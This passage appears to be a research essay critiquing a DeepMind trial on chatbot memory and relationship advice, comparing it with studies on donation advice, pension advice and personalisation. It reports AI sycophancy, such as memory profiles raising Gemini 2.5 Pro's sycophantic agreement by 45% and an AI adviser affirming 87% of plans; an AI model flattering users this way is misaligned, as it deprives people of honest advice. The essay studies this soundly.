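Akbulut and colleagues attribute the general rise to repeated use. But the topics also changed, from describing an ideal relationship to planning a difficult conversation, so more personal subjects may explain some of it. The rise in perceived competence does not show that the advice was good, since nobody told participants whether it was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, an assistant that had always argued for wrong answers still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback.

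*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also found little effect of memory in a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults. People noticed when a chatbot could draw on earlier chats, rating its memory at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 when it couldn't. They found the chatbot with memory no more likeable or engaging, but saw it as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 3 points out of 100.

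Memory may have changed how much people told the chatbot about themselves. The memory group disclosed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation, against 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Their disclosures also increased faster over the five days (p = 0.011). If the effect holds up, people disclose more to a chatbot that remembers them, which gives it more information to use in adapting to them.

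### The memory group had nothing to remember on day one

After each conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the first conversation, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower (p = 0.003) and the survey group 0.39 points lower (p < 0.001) than the control group.

Akbulut and colleagues put these gaps at 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations, but their standard deviation leaves out lasting differences between people. Measured against the full spread of ratings, both gaps are roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

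The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This can't easily explain the memory group's result, because on the first day its chatbot had no memories. The researchers point this out in a footnote and say the instructions may be responsible. Both personalised chatbots had the same guidance on personalising, which said that very few of their replies should be generic, so the memory group's chatbot had to follow it that day without knowing anything about the person.

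Intrusiveness could still explain the survey group's lower score. But that group scored only 0.05 points below the memory group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the profile may have had no effect of its own on day one.

Both personalised chatbots were also instructed to match the user's tone and avoid making the conversation more emotional. Akbulut and colleagues write that they changed the instructions for all groups to prevent such escalation, but the control prompt they published contains no such instruction. A fourth group, whose chatbot had the personalisation instructions for all five days but never received any facts, would have shown how much the instructions mattered.

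Willingness to act on the advice then rose in every group, and it rose faster in the survey group than in the control group (p = 0.046). The published coefficients imply that the survey group was still about 0.19 points behind on the fifth day and had closed only half of the gap, although Akbulut and colleagues write that it caught up.

The memory group is a better test of memory itself, because its instructions stayed the same while its chatbot went from having no information about the user to having a summary of four conversations. Over that time, the group gained only about 0.08 points relative to the control group, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

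A British trial found a small effect in the opposite direction. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those whose chatbot had their personal details said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the rest. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percentage points.

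The two trials may have had different results because they used different kinds of information about people. Luettgau and colleagues' chatbot had people's answers to 16 questions about the area of life they wanted to discuss. The DeepMind profile covered everything from diet to politics, and much of it would have been useless for advice about a quarrel.

### Borrowed uses for a paperclip

At the end of the fifth session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They expected 10 cents for each physically possible use and another $2 if every use on their list was possible. A window showed everyone the same 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. The researchers considered ten possible, such as changing a phone's SIM card, and ten impossible, such as extending a wifi signal.

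The trial tested for over-reliance by checking whether participants copied impossible suggestions, and neither personalised group copied reliably more of them than the control group. The test was imperfect because one of the "impossible" uses for a paperclip, as a replacement compass needle, works if the paperclip is magnetised steel.

In an exploratory analysis, the memory group copied about half a possible suggestion more than the control group (p = 0.027, d = 0.17). If the effect is real, it would be useful, because people got more workable ideas without clearly making more mistakes. But the result is fragile because the researchers ran many such analyses and didn't correct for the number of tests. The survey group also copied 0.28 more than the control group, so there is no clear sign that memory did anything a profile didn't.

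### Comfort with human advisers

Before and after the study, participants rated from 1 to 7 how comfortable they would be asking various advisers about personal issues. With earlier ratings taken into account, people in the control group were less comfortable at the end of the study asking humans than asking the chatbot, by 0.62 points for friends, 0.66 for experts such as therapists and 1.26 for acquaintances.

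Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but not in the survey group. Relative to comfort with the chatbot, comfort with experts was 0.30 points higher in the survey group than in the control group, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference for friends was 0.25 points and was not significant.

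The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a stored profile feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and can take a friend's place. The control group doesn't fit this explanation, because its comfort with human advisers also fell even though its chatbot recalled nothing.

It is also unclear whether the chatbots caused the fall, because this trial, unlike the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots, had no group that did not use a chatbot. Spending several days thinking about people who had hurt or drained them might have made participants warier of asking others for help.

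### Being known and being listened to

Suppose Ana wants to apologise to her sister for skipping a party. One chatbot has a record from an earlier conversation that her sister hates phone calls, so it suggests a letter. Another has no information about the sister and suggests a call, then changes its advice when Ana says a letter would be better.

Both chatbots end up recommending a letter, but only the one that first suggested a call changed its advice because of Ana's opinion. The other based its advice on a fact about her life, and might have recommended a letter even if she had preferred to call.

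The two can also gain influence for different reasons. Relevant facts can improve a chatbot's first suggestion, and better advice deserves more weight. A concession doesn't improve the first suggestion the chatbot makes next time. If Ana gives that suggestion more weight because the chatbot gave way before, she is reciprocating, as Mahmoodi and colleagues' students did with their human partners.

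The DeepMind trial varied only the information the chatbot had. People in all three groups could argue with their chatbots, which were instructed to let the user guide the conversation, but the researchers didn't measure how much the chatbots changed their positions in response. So the trial can't show whether people reward a chatbot for being influenced by them.

Memory may also make a chatbot more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, memory profiles based on real users' conversations were associated with a 45% increase in Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophantic agreement. Akbulut and colleagues call for research on how sycophancy and personalisation interact. Until researchers measure both in the same trial, an apparent effect of memory could be due to the chatbot agreeing more with the user.

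A trial could separate the effect of remembering users from the effect of yielding to them by comparing four chatbots: one that remembers, one that yields, one that does both and one that does neither. It would measure how much each chatbot influences users' answers to new questions. As in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, a chatbot's first answers shouldn't depend on how much it later yields.

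A chatbot that uses personal facts will usually give different first answers from one that doesn't. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing questions to which those facts are irrelevant, such as how much an object weighs or costs, and having the chatbot mention those facts only in the surrounding conversation.

They would also need to check that people felt listened to rather than better known. Participants in the DeepMind trial were asked whether the chatbot seemed to know them well. To measure listening, they could use the questionnaire from *Feeling heard*, which performed similarly in Dutch and American samples. A chatbot that yields should raise scores on that questionnaire without making people feel better known.

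### What people say about advice and what they do with it

In the DeepMind trial, people reported whether they would act on the advice, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, real money depended on the decision, so reports can be compared with behaviour.

About a quarter of its 572 participants served as advisers. The rest chose how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Those who had an adviser, either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, named a provisional amount before the conversation.

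| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Trustworthiness of the adviser (1–7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| How much the advice changed their mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |

People advised by the AI said their minds had been changed more than people with human advisers did (p = 0.048). But donations didn't differ reliably between the two groups, even after the researchers allowed for the provisional amounts (p = 0.198). The difference in reported mind-changing was 0.27 standard deviations, about as large as the day-one gaps in the DeepMind trial, so those gaps could also have existed without any detectable difference in what people did afterwards.

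The donation experiment isn't a perfect check on self-reports. Some people may have raised their donation after the chat and others lowered it, which would leave the average unchanged. Only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, and when the analysis included only these people, the difference in reported mind-changing was no longer significant.

The study's title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is too strong. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with the AI lowering the average donation by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raising it by about £1.

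The AI may have had little effect on people's decisions because it adapted so much to them. It affirmed most people's plans, so they had little reason to revise them. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) instead assigned people an AI recommendation for investing a pension. After seeing it, 81% changed their portfolios, though most moved only part of the way toward the recommendation. Those who got a riskier recommendation chose riskier investments. AI advice can evidently change decisions when it differs from what people already planned.

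People's reports of following advice give some indication of whether they actually follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

The share of people who report following advice can also be high when there was little advice to follow. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 75.6% of people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had only chatted about their hobbies.

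In the DeepMind trial, people in the memory group reported being less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's relationship advice, but they then copied slightly more of an AI assistant's workable ideas for a paperclip. Both results could be true because the tasks were so different, but the ratings alone would have suggested that the chatbot with memory had made people more resistant to AI advice in general.
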